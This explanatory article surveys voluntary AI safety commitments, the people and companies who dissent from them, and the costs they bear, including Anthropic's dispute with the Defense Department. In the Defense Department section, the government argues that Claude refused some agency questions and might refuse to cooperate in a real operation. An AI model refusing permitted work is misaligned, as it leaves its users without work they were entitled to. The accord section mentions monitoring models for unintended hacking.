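# Who publicly dissents from voluntary AI safety commitments, and what it costs them

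## Voluntary safety commitments and the ways of dissenting from them

Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI systems have publicly promised to test models before release, guard them against theft and, in some cases, withhold a model whose dangers they cannot contain. A voluntary safety commitment is a public promise by an AI developer to take safety measures that no law requires at the time. Researchers and engineers have also developed safety norms, which are shared expectations, written or unwritten, about responsible AI development or publication. Peers enforce these norms through approval and blame. For example, a researcher who finds a way around a model's safeguards is expected to tell the developer before publishing it.

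Both the promises and the norms have critics inside and outside the companies. Some think the companies promise more caution than the danger justifies or guard against the wrong harms. Others think the promises are too weak, or that the companies break them. Several critics have lost jobs, money or professional standing after speaking out, though the reason is often disputed.

### The main commitments and who can enforce them

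In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI accepted eight commitments at the Biden White House. The fact sheet, available in full as AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), includes commitments to test models' security before release, protect model weights (the numerical parameters of a trained model), mark AI-generated content, and research bias and privacy. Nobody can enforce these commitments as such. The fact sheet contains no penalty and names no auditor, a gap that the Associated Press pointed out at the time in a report that Crooks and Liars (2023) quoted.

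The Frontier AI Safety Commitments followed in May 2024, at a summit in Seoul. Sixteen organisations signed at first, including companies from China and the United Arab Emirates, and the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that others had joined by February 2025. The text, in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), is more demanding than its predecessor. Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework, to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if no safeguard could keep the risk below the threshold. The British and South Korean governments announced the commitments but gained no power to enforce them.

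A safety framework is a developer's own document setting out which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. The best known are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. The company that writes a framework also interprets it, judges whether a model has crossed a threshold, and can amend the text. California has partly limited this discretion since January 2026 by requiring the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties. Older frameworks began as voluntary commitments, even where the law now requires them.

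The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, is a borderline case of a voluntary commitment. Companies choose whether to sign it, and Meta declined. But the code describes ways of meeting duties that the EU's AI Act already imposes on developers of general-purpose models, so a signatory is mostly choosing how to comply with a law. The Commission can enforce the Act against companies that never signed the code, and has had the power to impose fines since August 2026.

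The newest commitment is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI), which Trump signed on 29 September 2026 with executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Each company is to monitor its models for dangerous capabilities and unintended hacking, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent external auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee the rest. The signatories committed to this "regardless of whether this is required of companies" (*White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, The Western Journal, 2026).

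The accord is not legally binding, though Trump called it "morally binding". It gives the government no new power to fine a company or block a model, which leaves political, investor and reputational pressure, according to Outlook India's *Trump Says AI Deal Is ‘Morally Binding’, Urges Tech Giants To ‘Self-Police’*. Trump also suggested that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise", according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. At a later meeting, on 3 December, the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). There is no penalty for missing these deadlines either, but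 they make it easier for outsiders to point out when a particular company has missed one.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six ways of governing AI and rates the laboratories' voluntary commitments as the weakest in institutional design. Rost acknowledges that the ratings are one analyst's judgement, but the paper's test of accountability, which comes from the political scientist Mark Bovens, is still useful. It requires that somebody can observe what the governed party does, that a competent body can demand a justification, and that this body can impose consequences. The Seoul signatories offer some of the information needed, with an exception for sensitive commercial material. Under the accord, an auditor and a board committee can ask questions, but the company hires the auditor and the committee is part of its own board. A public authority can impose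 consequences only where a statute backs the promise, as in the EU and California.

The definition requires a commitment to be public as well as voluntary. According to the Center for American Progress, a think tank, the Trump administration finished a voluntary framework for developers of frontier models in early August 2026 and declined to publish it. On 9 September, a coalition of advocacy groups asked the president to release it (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). A company that accepts such terms in confidence has an agreement with the government but has not made a voluntary safety commitment, because outsiders cannot tell what it promised.

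The Center for American Progress also describes how the administration applied export controls in June to two Anthropic models, Fable and Mythos, which forced their removal from public access. A government that can do this has considerable leverage over a company deciding whether to sign a commitment. A promise made in that position still counts as voluntary under the definition, because no law required the measures, but it would be naive to call it a free choice.

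### What counts as dissent

Dissent is an open statement or act that challenges a commitment, a norm, or the way a company keeps them. It must be traceable to its author or at least to an insider. Four other kinds of conduct resemble dissent.

Silent non-compliance is the easiest to distinguish from dissent. A company that promises to test its models and then skips the tests has broken its commitment without disputing it, and usually wants people to keep believing the promise.

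Devin Kim, a former engineer at Elon Musk's company xAI, says he complained repeatedly to his supervisors that the company was failing to prioritise safety while developing its chatbot Grok. Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) reports his further claim that xAI fired him in September 2025, before he was due to give a presentation on safety to its leadership. These are allegations in a lawsuit, which does not establish that they are true. By Kim's account, his complaints stayed inside the company, so the dissent here is the lawsuit, which is public and carries his name.

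Leaking means passing confidential information to outsiders without permission. People can leak without objecting to anything the company has promised, or dissent using only published facts. An insider does both by releasing a confidential document to show that the company is breaking a commitment.

Whistleblowing is the reporting of wrongdoing to someone able to act on it, such as a regulator or a board. It counts as dissent only when it is done openly, and it can be confidential. It also presupposes wrongdoing, which makes it hard to apply to voluntary commitments, because a company may break one without breaking any law. Current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind made this point in the "Right to Warn" open letter of 4 June 2024. Computer Weekly's *AI firms can’t be trusted to voluntarily share risk information* (2024) quotes their argument that ordinary whistleblower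 protections "focus on illegal activity", whereas many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

Some signatories gave their names and others did not, so the definition of dissent includes statements traceable only to an unnamed insider. The signatories wanted employees to be free to report their concerns to the public until their company had an adequate anonymous process that reached its board, regulators and an independent expert body. Once that process existed, they accepted that employees should use it first. OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous hotline and a Safety and Security Committee, and that it had to protect its technology from disclosures that could help malicious actors. Both sides agreed that internal channels matter, but they disagreed over whether the existing ones were adequate.

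### Too strict, wrong aim, too weak

The too-strict objection is that a commitment or norm calls for more caution than the risk warrants. A critic of the Seoul commitments, for example, could argue that the thresholds rest on speculative estimates, while withholding a useful model would certainly harm people who had no say. This dispute is about the size of the risk and the harm from delay, and is separate from opposition to regulation. Trump has argued that the United States should not "stifle" AI development with regulation, yet he signed an accord that calls for audits from companies.

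The wrong-aim objection is that a commitment or norm addresses the wrong harms or serves the wrong interests. It applies more to some texts than to others. The companies that signed in 2023 promised to prioritise research on harmful bias, discrimination and privacy, alongside testing for biological and cyber risks. In Seoul they again promised research on societal risks, but they based the thresholds for holding a model back on severe risks. The examples in the 2026 accord are cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical threats and models that hack. Someone who considers discrimination the most pressing harm would therefore find less to welcome in the 2026 accord than in the 2023 commitments. More evidence about catastrophic risk may not settle this disagreement, because it is partly about whose injuries should come first.

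Critics who raise the too-weak objection say that a commitment is insufficient, or that a company has diluted it or is not keeping it. The law professors who commented on the White House accord raised this objection at once. In MercoPress' *Trump and six tech companies sign a voluntary artificial intelligence safety accord* (2026), Jeannie Paterson of the University of Melbourne warns that self-regulation could mean "only minimal safeguards", and Kimberlee Weatherall of the University of Sydney complains that companies can "define what counts as safety". Weatherall's remark could support the too-weak objection, if companies will set low standards, or the objection that the accord has the wrong aim, if they will pick the harms that suit them.

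Some people who call a voluntary commitment too weak still welcome it. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who also endorsed the Right to Warn letter, welcomed the Seoul commitments as an important step while saying that regulation would have to accompany them.

Anyone can read a published commitment and argue that it is insufficient, or compare two versions and show that the company has weakened it. But to show that a company is not keeping its commitment, a critic usually needs to know what happens inside the company, which gives employees a large advantage over outsiders.

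### Sanctions and independence

A sanction is a harm that others impose on someone for dissenting. Dismissal and lawsuits are formal sanctions. Informal ones include shunning and the loss of access to models, data or meetings. Retaliation is a sanction that an employer imposes on an employee for raising a concern. A pretext is a stated reason that conceals the real reason for a sanction.

The word "because" in these definitions can be hard to apply. At the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three researchers who had posted regularly about AI safety in the preceding weeks. In an AFP report carried by The Standard, the company said its investigation had confirmed that they "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". The matter included work with a third-party evaluator, an outside organisation that tests a developer's models or examines its safety practices.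 The researchers did not immediately respond to AFP. The posts and dismissals are established, but a causal link between them is not, since outspoken employees can break rules and employers can also look for a broken rule to use against them.

A dissenter's exposure to sanctions depends on how independent they are of their employer, their funders and their professional community. Employees depend on their employer through salary, shares and contracts. Those who leave before their promised shares vest, or become their own, may forfeit a large sum, and a non-disparagement agreement can forbid them to criticise the company even after they leave. Independence from funders matters most to academics, non-profit groups and third-party evaluators, who need grants, fees or access to models that others can withdraw. Independence from a professional community is harder to measure. A researcher with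 a secure post and private means may still rely on colleagues for invitations, co-authors and a good reputation, and colleagues can make a dissenter's life unpleasant without any formal decision.

Because of these dependencies, outsiders cannot tell whether an employee with unvested shares who says nothing agrees with the company or cannot afford to disagree. The Right to Warn signatories observed that the companies hold substantial non-public information about the adequacy of their own protective measures. The people who are best placed to say whether a company keeps its promises are therefore often those with the most to lose by speaking publicly.

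### Three hard cases

A company that loosens or drops its own promise is dissenting from it if it defends the change in public. The argument that the old version demanded too much is the too-strict objection, whoever makes it. In the Seoul text, signatories reserved the right to let their approaches "evolve" as long as they published their reasons, so a company can dissent from its own framework and still keep the Seoul commitment to explain itself. A company that deletes a promise without comment is not dissenting, and if it signed in Seoul, it is also breaking that commitment. Minor technical revisions are not dissent, because they don't challenge the promise being revised.

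Dissent has to be open, so a researcher who resigns without alleging any breach does not dissent merely by leaving. Nolan's *X-odus* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Jimmy Ba, a co-founder of xAI who led research and safety efforts there, announced his departure in a post that thanked Musk. Tony Wu, another co-founder, left at about the same time, not long after xAI had for weeks allowed users to create fake nude images of people. The Decoder's *Half of xAI's co-founders have now left Elon Musk's AI startup* (2026) judges his departure probably unconnected with that affair, despite the suspicious timing, and points to his friendly farewell to Musk. A polite goodbye is weak evidence of what someone privately thinks, particularly if they still hold shares, but neither farewell contained a reported challenge to xAI's safety practices.

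Leaving does count as dissent if the person makes such a challenge, even without accusing anyone of breaking a specific promise. Jacob Coxon dissented when he left Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that the leading laboratories were "gambling with our lives", because Anthropic and its main rivals had publicly promised to develop AI responsibly.

The last case is Benjamin De Kraker, who worked on xAI's human data team. On 8 February 2025 he posted a personal ranking of AI models for writing code. He put xAI's unreleased Grok 3 just below several OpenAI models at the top, with the note "expected, tbd". According to his account, quoted in Windows Central's *Elon Musk says it's "weird" that an xAI engineer was forced to* (2025), xAI said the mention of Grok 3 was confidential and told him to delete the post or be dismissed. He refused and resigned, so xAI did not dismiss him. Al-Sibai's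 *Elon Musk’s AI Company Just Sacked an Engineer for Posting About Its* uses "sacked" in its headline, but the text describes a forced resignation.

De Kraker objected that the company and Musk had both talked about Grok 3 in public, and Musk replied, "That's weird." De Kraker suspected that xAI's real objection was to the ranking ("Maybe. Probably."), which would make confidentiality a pretext. That is possible, but the evidence is thin. An employer may acknowledge that a product exists and still not want its staff to publish guesses about how well it will perform, and the only account of xAI's side of the exchange is De Kraker's.

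De Kraker was not dissenting over safety on either reading, so his case cannot be counted among the penalties for such dissent. A ranking of coding ability challenges no safety commitment or norm, and his later complaint was about free speech. If he was right about the motive, xAI threatened to fire an employee for an unflattering opinion of a product, and other employees there might well bear that in mind before criticising anything else.

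## Companies that refuse, rewrite or ignore commitments, and what it costs them

A company that dislikes a safety commitment can refuse to sign it, sign only part of it, rewrite it later, or sign it and then ignore it. Ignoring a commitment may weaken it as much as dissent does, but it isn't a form of dissent.

### Refusal, partial signature, revision and silence

The best-known outright refusal is Meta's decision not to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Joel Kaplan, the company's chief global affairs officer, announced it on LinkedIn in July 2025. He said that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and that some of its measures went far beyond the AI Act. He also warned that it would slow the development of advanced models in Europe and hurt the businesses that build on them. The European Commission holds that signing reduces legal uncertainty, because it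 gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply with the Act. Kaplan's complaint about scope is harder to dismiss, because if the code is stricter than the law, signatories take on duties that no legislature approved.

As a non-signatory, Meta must show by other means that it obeys the Act, and the Commission has warned that such companies may receive more requests for information.

Elon Musk's xAI signed one of the code's three chapters later the same month. It accepted the chapter on safety and security but rejected those on transparency and copyright, which puts it in the same position as Meta on those two subjects. It argued that the copyright rules were overreach and that other requirements would damage innovation. Although xAI signed the safety chapter, the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly scorecard from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, found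 that the company's own safety framework names nobody with the authority to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release. The index called the framework's thresholds "effectively non-binding".

Anthropic openly rewrote one of its commitments. Earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge and made any pause depend partly on what competitors were doing. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that unilateral commitments no longer made sense when rivals were racing ahead.

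Anthropic already had rivals when it made the promise in 2023, so their existence cannot explain the change. The company's fuller explanation is that it had hoped its policy would encourage other developers and governments to adopt similar rules, and that this had not happened to the extent it needed. That reason is coherent, but it means the original pledge was weaker than it looked, because it depended on what others would do. Version 3.0, which replaced the old pledge, remains in force, and the Future of Life Institute has asked Anthropic to reverse the change.

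Mistral, the leading French developer, and Z.ai, a Chinese company formerly called Zhipu AI, are the clearest examples of companies silently ignoring a commitment. Both promised to publish a safety framework when they signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024. Two years later neither had one, according to the Future of Life Institute. DeepSeek had none either, but it had not made that promise, as it was not among the sixteen original signatories in Seoul.

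Silence is harder to detect when a company reports on some of its commitments but not others. In December 2024 the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University, asked companies that had accepted the 2023 White House commitments what they had done about each numbered promise. Google went through the commitments one by one. Schrantz (2025), replying for Amazon, sent a general statement that covered adversarial testing, bug reports from outsiders and the marking of AI-generated images, but contained nothing specific about the promise to protect model weights. Amazon may well have had good protections, but the Brennan Center could not tell from the reply and had no power to demand a better one.

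### The AI Safety Index

For its July 2026 edition, the institute gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June and sorted it under 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance. Most of the evidence came from public documents and news reports. The institute also sent the companies a 35-question survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A to F, each in the areas they knew best, using fixed standards rather than comparing companies with one another. The institute averaged the grades within each area and then averaged the areas. It keeps individual grades confidential, so readers cannot tell whether a low average means that most of the experts agreed or that a few graded harshly.

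| Company | Overall grade | Score (maximum 4.3) | Grade in winter 2025 | Safety frameworks | Answered survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B- | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | C | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D | C- | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D | D- | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | D- | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | D | No |
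| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | D | F | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | Not graded | F | No |

The reviewers concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to stop on their own if a model approached a danger threshold. Anthropic did so in version 3.0 of its safety framework. OpenAI's revised Preparedness Framework allows it to adjust its safeguards in response to what competitors do. According to the index, Google DeepMind had "effectively voided" the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework. The index gives less detail about Meta's changes. One reviewer said Anthropic's retreat in particular had undermined safety frameworks "across the board". The worry is that if every company may relax its safeguards when a rival does, the safeguards of the least careful company will determine how careful the others are.

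Mistral is the only company whose reply appears in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. It said that the index penalises developers of open-weight models, which customers can download, modify and fit with their own safety controls. It also objected to "a handful of companies deciding, behind closed doors, what's safe for everyone else". The argument that the index has the wrong aim has some force against a scorecard that rewards centralised control, but it does not explain why Mistral has no published framework, since Meta has also released open-weight models and has published one.

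The Future of Life Institute campaigns on AI risk as well as grading companies. Axios notes that it has long pressed for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several of its reviewers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, share that concern. Its priorities also affect what companies can earn marks for. Of the ten indicators for information sharing, one is whether a company answered the institute's own survey, and another is whether it endorsed the institute's October 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely.

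The institute also concedes that it cannot verify companies' statements about themselves and has to assume official reports are truthful. Its claims about weakened pledges are more reliable than its grades, because anyone can compare the old and new versions of a framework, while the difference between a C and a D+ depends much more on the panel's judgement.

### The dispute over slowing down

By the summer of 2026, some of the companies that had dropped their unilateral pause pledges spoke favourably of a collective pause. Anthropic and OpenAI had each endorsed having the option to slow or stop frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive had said he would support a pause. As the Future of Life Institute points out, these offers came with heavy conditions. Well-funded companies in several countries, including the United States and China, would all have to stop at the same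 time, on identical terms that others could verify. No company offered to pause first, and the proposals did not say what would trigger a pause or who would decide when it ended.

Industry leaders disagreed more openly in September. In the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside the companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and seeking global cooperation. He committed Anthropic to admitting the evaluators whatever its rivals did. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that the frontier needed pacing and promised to match the commitment on evaluators. ETV Bharat reported that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg considered an industry-wide slowdown unnecessary and cited Meta's decision to delay its Muse model over safety and security concerns, an example that implies companies can make such decisions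 for themselves. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, also opposed slowing down.

All four positions suit the businesses of the men who hold them. Meta earns most of its money from advertising and is trying to catch up with the leading developers, so an agreed slowdown might leave it stuck behind them. Zuckerberg also controls a majority of the shareholder votes, so he can decide whether to delay a model without winning over other investors. Nvidia sells the chips other companies use to train and run their models, and slower development would probably mean fewer orders. It also has a stake in the growth of OpenAI and Anthropic, having invested in both.

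Anthropic and OpenAI are ahead of most competitors, and they would keep that lead in a coordinated slowdown but lose it by slowing down alone. Both are public benefit corporations, whose directors may weigh a public purpose against profit, but they need enormous amounts of capital. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. Its new shareholders presumably do not want it to stop developing AI.

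People can sincerely hold a belief that also makes them money, so none of this settles who is right. Making a sacrifice regardless of what others do would be better evidence of conviction. Amodei's promise to admit evaluators and Zuckerberg's delayed model each provide a little of that evidence. But nobody on Amodei's side has promised to slow the most advanced work alone, and whether to slow that work is the central question.

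### A model of refusing, complying and cheating

Openly refusing a commitment may be less harmful than it looks. In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) used game theory to study developers who can decline a safety commitment but are punished if they make one and break it.

In their model, two developers race through a series of development steps, working either safely or unsafely at each one. Safe work proceeds at speed 1 and costs extra, while unsafe work avoids that cost and proceeds at a higher speed, *s*. Along the way, the developers share a modest market income in proportion to their speed. The first to finish takes a much larger prize, which they split if they tie. If the winner has worked unsafely, a disaster destroys everything it has gained with probability *r*.

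Two unsafe developers reach the prize *s* times as fast as two safe ones, but they keep it only with probability 1 − *r*. If the prize is large enough to outweigh everything else, developers as a group gain from unsafe work when *s*(1 − *r*) is greater than 1, that is, when *r* is below 1 − 1/*s*. A single developer has a further incentive to work unsafely, because it can beat a safe rival and keep the whole prize. Against a rival who is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, its expected prize per step from unsafe work is 3*s*(1 − *r*) times what it would get from safe work. Unsafe work therefore remains attractive to the individual developer until *r* reaches 1 − 1/(3*s*).

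Han and colleagues mostly set *s* at 1.5, which puts the two thresholds at about 0.33 and 0.78. If the risk of disaster is below 0.33, cutting corners is better for both the group and the individual developer. Above 0.78, working safely is better for both. Between these values, developers would all be better off if everyone worked safely, but each has reason to cut corners. They need outside pressure only in this middle range.

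The model then adds a stage before the race, in which each developer can offer to work safely. The commitment takes effect only if both agree. A developer may:

- decline to commit and work unsafely;
- decline to commit but work safely anyway;
- commit and comply, leaving any punishment to others;
- commit, comply and punish a partner who cheats;
- commit and then cheat.

Punishment slows down a developer that breaks its commitment. Either the other developer or an outside institution can impose it, but the other developer loses some speed by doing so. A developer that refuses to commit isn't punished, but developers that were willing to commit respond by working unsafely too, which removes the refuser's advantage.

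Han and colleagues calculated how the behaviour of 100 developers would change if they tended to copy the more successful ones and occasionally tried something different. At low risk, most ended up openly refusing to commit and working unsafely, which in the model is the best outcome for the group. In the lower part of the middle range of risk, developers who committed and punished cheats came to dominate. At high risk, most worked safely without any commitment. Cheats survived when punishment hurt the punisher too much relative to how much it hurt them. Punishing all unsafe work, even by developers who had promised nothing, did worse at low risk because it suppressed worthwhile risk-taking.

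On this account, other developers should leave an open refuser alone and concentrate on those who sign and cheat. Meta's case partly fits, because nobody can fine Meta for declining to sign a voluntary code and its rivals knew where it stood. But Meta is still subject to the AI Act, while refusers in the model are free to do as they like. The model doesn't cover xAI's partial signature, because it assumes a developer either commits or does not.

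Mistral and Z.ai fit the model better. Both promised in Seoul to publish safety frameworks, failed to do so, and suffered little more than bad grades from a non-profit. In the model, cheats persist when punishment is weak, and these two companies have gone two years without publishing. The grades don't specifically measure broken promises either. Z.ai ranked above xAI, although xAI has published a framework.

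Like the successful punishers in the model's middle range, Anthropic's version 3.0 makes caution depend on what rivals do. Han and colleagues find that this conditional approach makes refusal unprofitable, whereas the index's reviewers fear that it starts a race to the bottom. In the model, developers can make a binding agreement before the race and punish whoever breaks it. Without such an agreement, the same strategy leads everyone to cut corners, so Anthropic's revision makes sense only as part of a binding agreement, and none exists yet.

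The model also leaves out something that matters a great deal to the companies' critics. A disaster costs the unsafe developer its winnings and harms nobody else, so "best for the group" means best for the developers. If an accident could injure the public, unsafe work would be justified only at a much lower risk than the model allows. Even within the model, nobody can be sure in advance which range a real technology falls into. Zuckerberg and Amodei could accept every equation and still disagree about whether to slow down. (The Future of Life Institute helped to fund the research, so it has a connection with the model as well as the index.)

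### What refusing and rewriting have cost

The documented consequences for these companies are small. In Europe, the direct regulatory burden on Meta and xAI is the extra work of proving that they comply with the AI Act, because Meta rejected the code of practice and xAI rejected some of its chapters. That work could become expensive if the Commission opens an investigation, but any penalty would be for breaking the Act, not for rejecting the code.

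Companies that broke or weakened promises have not clearly received worse ratings either. Anthropic kept its C+ after abandoning the pause pledge, and Google DeepMind kept its C. Meta rose from D to D+ even though it had refused the EU code and, in the reviewers' opinion, retreated on pausing. Of the four, only OpenAI dropped a grade. Each grade averages six areas, so a company that weakens a promise but publishes more test results may keep the same grade. Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, told Axios that the survey was already influencing discussions inside companies and that more than half of them had taken part. He has an obvious interest in saying so, and xAI failed to respond for the first time since the index began.

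Investors seem to have been untroubled by Anthropic's revision. Nine months later the company raised what Adevărul describes as the largest sum ever in a stock market listing, and its shares closed 17 per cent above the offer price on their first day of trading. Customers had little reason to object to Meta's decision on the code, because the decision did not release Meta from any legal duty that protected them.

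Staff departures are harder to interpret. When Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, seven months after the revision, he warned about the leading laboratories in general. His warning shows that at least one employee thought the industry's conduct was bad enough to leave over, but it is weak evidence that he left because of version 3.0.

### Anthropic and the Defense Department

Anthropic suffered a far larger penalty in a dispute that began because it would not give up two safety limits. American defence and intelligence agencies have used its model Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. No law required these limits. They were contract terms, but Anthropic also defended them in public, which makes them very similar to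 a voluntary safety commitment.

The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the relationship broke down. In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave, and that AI allowed forms of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

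On 24 February 2026, the day the weaker Responsible Scaling Policy took effect, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that can exclude a supplier from government work. He also threatened to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei replied publicly that the company "cannot in good conscience" accept. On 27 February, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even work unrelated to the military. In early March, the government formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes.

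The government mainly argued that a private supplier should not have a veto over military operations. It also said that Claude might be unreliable at a dangerous moment. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes two pieces of evidence for this. Researchers at one agency had put questions to Claude that it would not answer, and Anthropic had claimed that its terms of use ruled out a military operation that might take place. The department said people could die if Claude refused to cooperate during a real operation. The government also claimed at first that Anthropic could access its software after delivery, but later dropped that claim.

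Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts. In March the California court blocked the broader measures while the case continued. In its order, which appears online as *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*, the court mentioned submissions from outside groups arguing that the government's actions were chilling open discussion of AI safety. On 27 August the court ruled largely in Anthropic's favour, holding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism and denied it a fair chance to respond.

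The judge found the government's conduct hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. Hegseth had threatened to declare Anthropic essential only days before declaring it a risk, and the department kept negotiating with the company afterwards. The refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention involved an ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic had worked promptly to resolve them. The judge said the department was free to buy from another company, but that this did not entitle it to impose such broad penalties.

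The federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on 25 September, by two votes to one, in a case about the other statute. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* attributes much of the difference to the statutes' wording. The law in the California case concerns the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a system, while the one in Washington covers "any person", so the majority did not need to find hostile intent. It thought Anthropic's training of Claude could constrain military operations even if the company had no access to the model afterwards. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented and would have required malicious intent under this law too.

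The two courts disagreed about the government's motive, and the wording of the statutes cannot explain why. On the same underlying facts, the California judge found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it, while the Washington majority found no connection with the company's public advocacy and attributed the order to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term. The Washington account is plausible, since the order would have been unnecessary if Anthropic had accepted "all lawful uses". But a customer whose terms are refused ordinarily buys elsewhere, and the government's initial measures went much further. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that one of the judges, Neomi Rao, called Claude "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May. The government had conceded in California that the same is true of other AI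 models, so opacity alone cannot explain why it singled out Anthropic.

Both rulings remain in force. The California injunction blocks the broader measures, but the department can still exclude Anthropic from its own contracts and order contractors to remove Claude from work on those contracts. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and on 18 November the administration urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

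Anthropic says the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in lost business and damaged its reputation. Adevărul stresses that this is the company's own estimate and that no court has awarded it damages. The loss did not prevent the record share sale in November. A smaller supplier that relied on government work might not have survived the same treatment.

Keeping the two limits did not satisfy Anthropic's critics on the other side. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute praised its red lines but criticised its "questionable military engagements", including a reported link between its technology and an attack on a school in Minab during the American campaign against Iran. Amodei said he did not know how the military had used the system, but that such a use would not have crossed the company's red lines because a human made the final decision.

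The outside institution in Han and colleagues' model punishes only developers who break a promise to work safely, so the model does not cover this case, in which the Defense Department punished a developer for refusing to abandon its limits. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the Washington ruling may let agencies use the statute against any American supplier whose restrictions conflict with what the government wants to do. If the ruling survives, an AI company that sells to the military will have to consider whether it could afford to lose that business by keeping a limit on how customers may use its models before it publishes one.

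## Researchers who say the safety norms are too strict or aimed at the wrong harms

Researchers were arguing about how much caution AI deserves well before any company had a safety framework. Some think developers are too cautious and, in particular, should publish their models' weights so that anyone can download and modify them. Others think the norms address the wrong harms. Both groups tend to think talk of catastrophe is overblown, but the first mostly wants fewer restrictions on developers, while many in the second want tougher laws.

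### The case for less caution

Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng have argued most prominently that the safety norms are too strict. LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, was Meta's chief AI scientist while also a professor at New York University, until he left Meta at the end of 2025 to start his own company. Ng co-founded the online-education company Coursera, teaches at Stanford and runs a fund that starts AI companies. In April 2023 they held an online discussion opposing the Future of Life Institute's call for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. They argued that governments should regulate products released to the public and leave research alone.

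Part of their case is that today's systems are not dangerous enough to justify special precautions. In a 2019 article for *Scientific American*, LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that people confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate. Social animals got that drive from evolution, they argued, and AI systems did not evolve. LeCun also thinks language models cannot reach human-level intelligence, because they learn too little about the physical world from text. If he is right, a framework designed for such intelligence covers something the present technology cannot produce.

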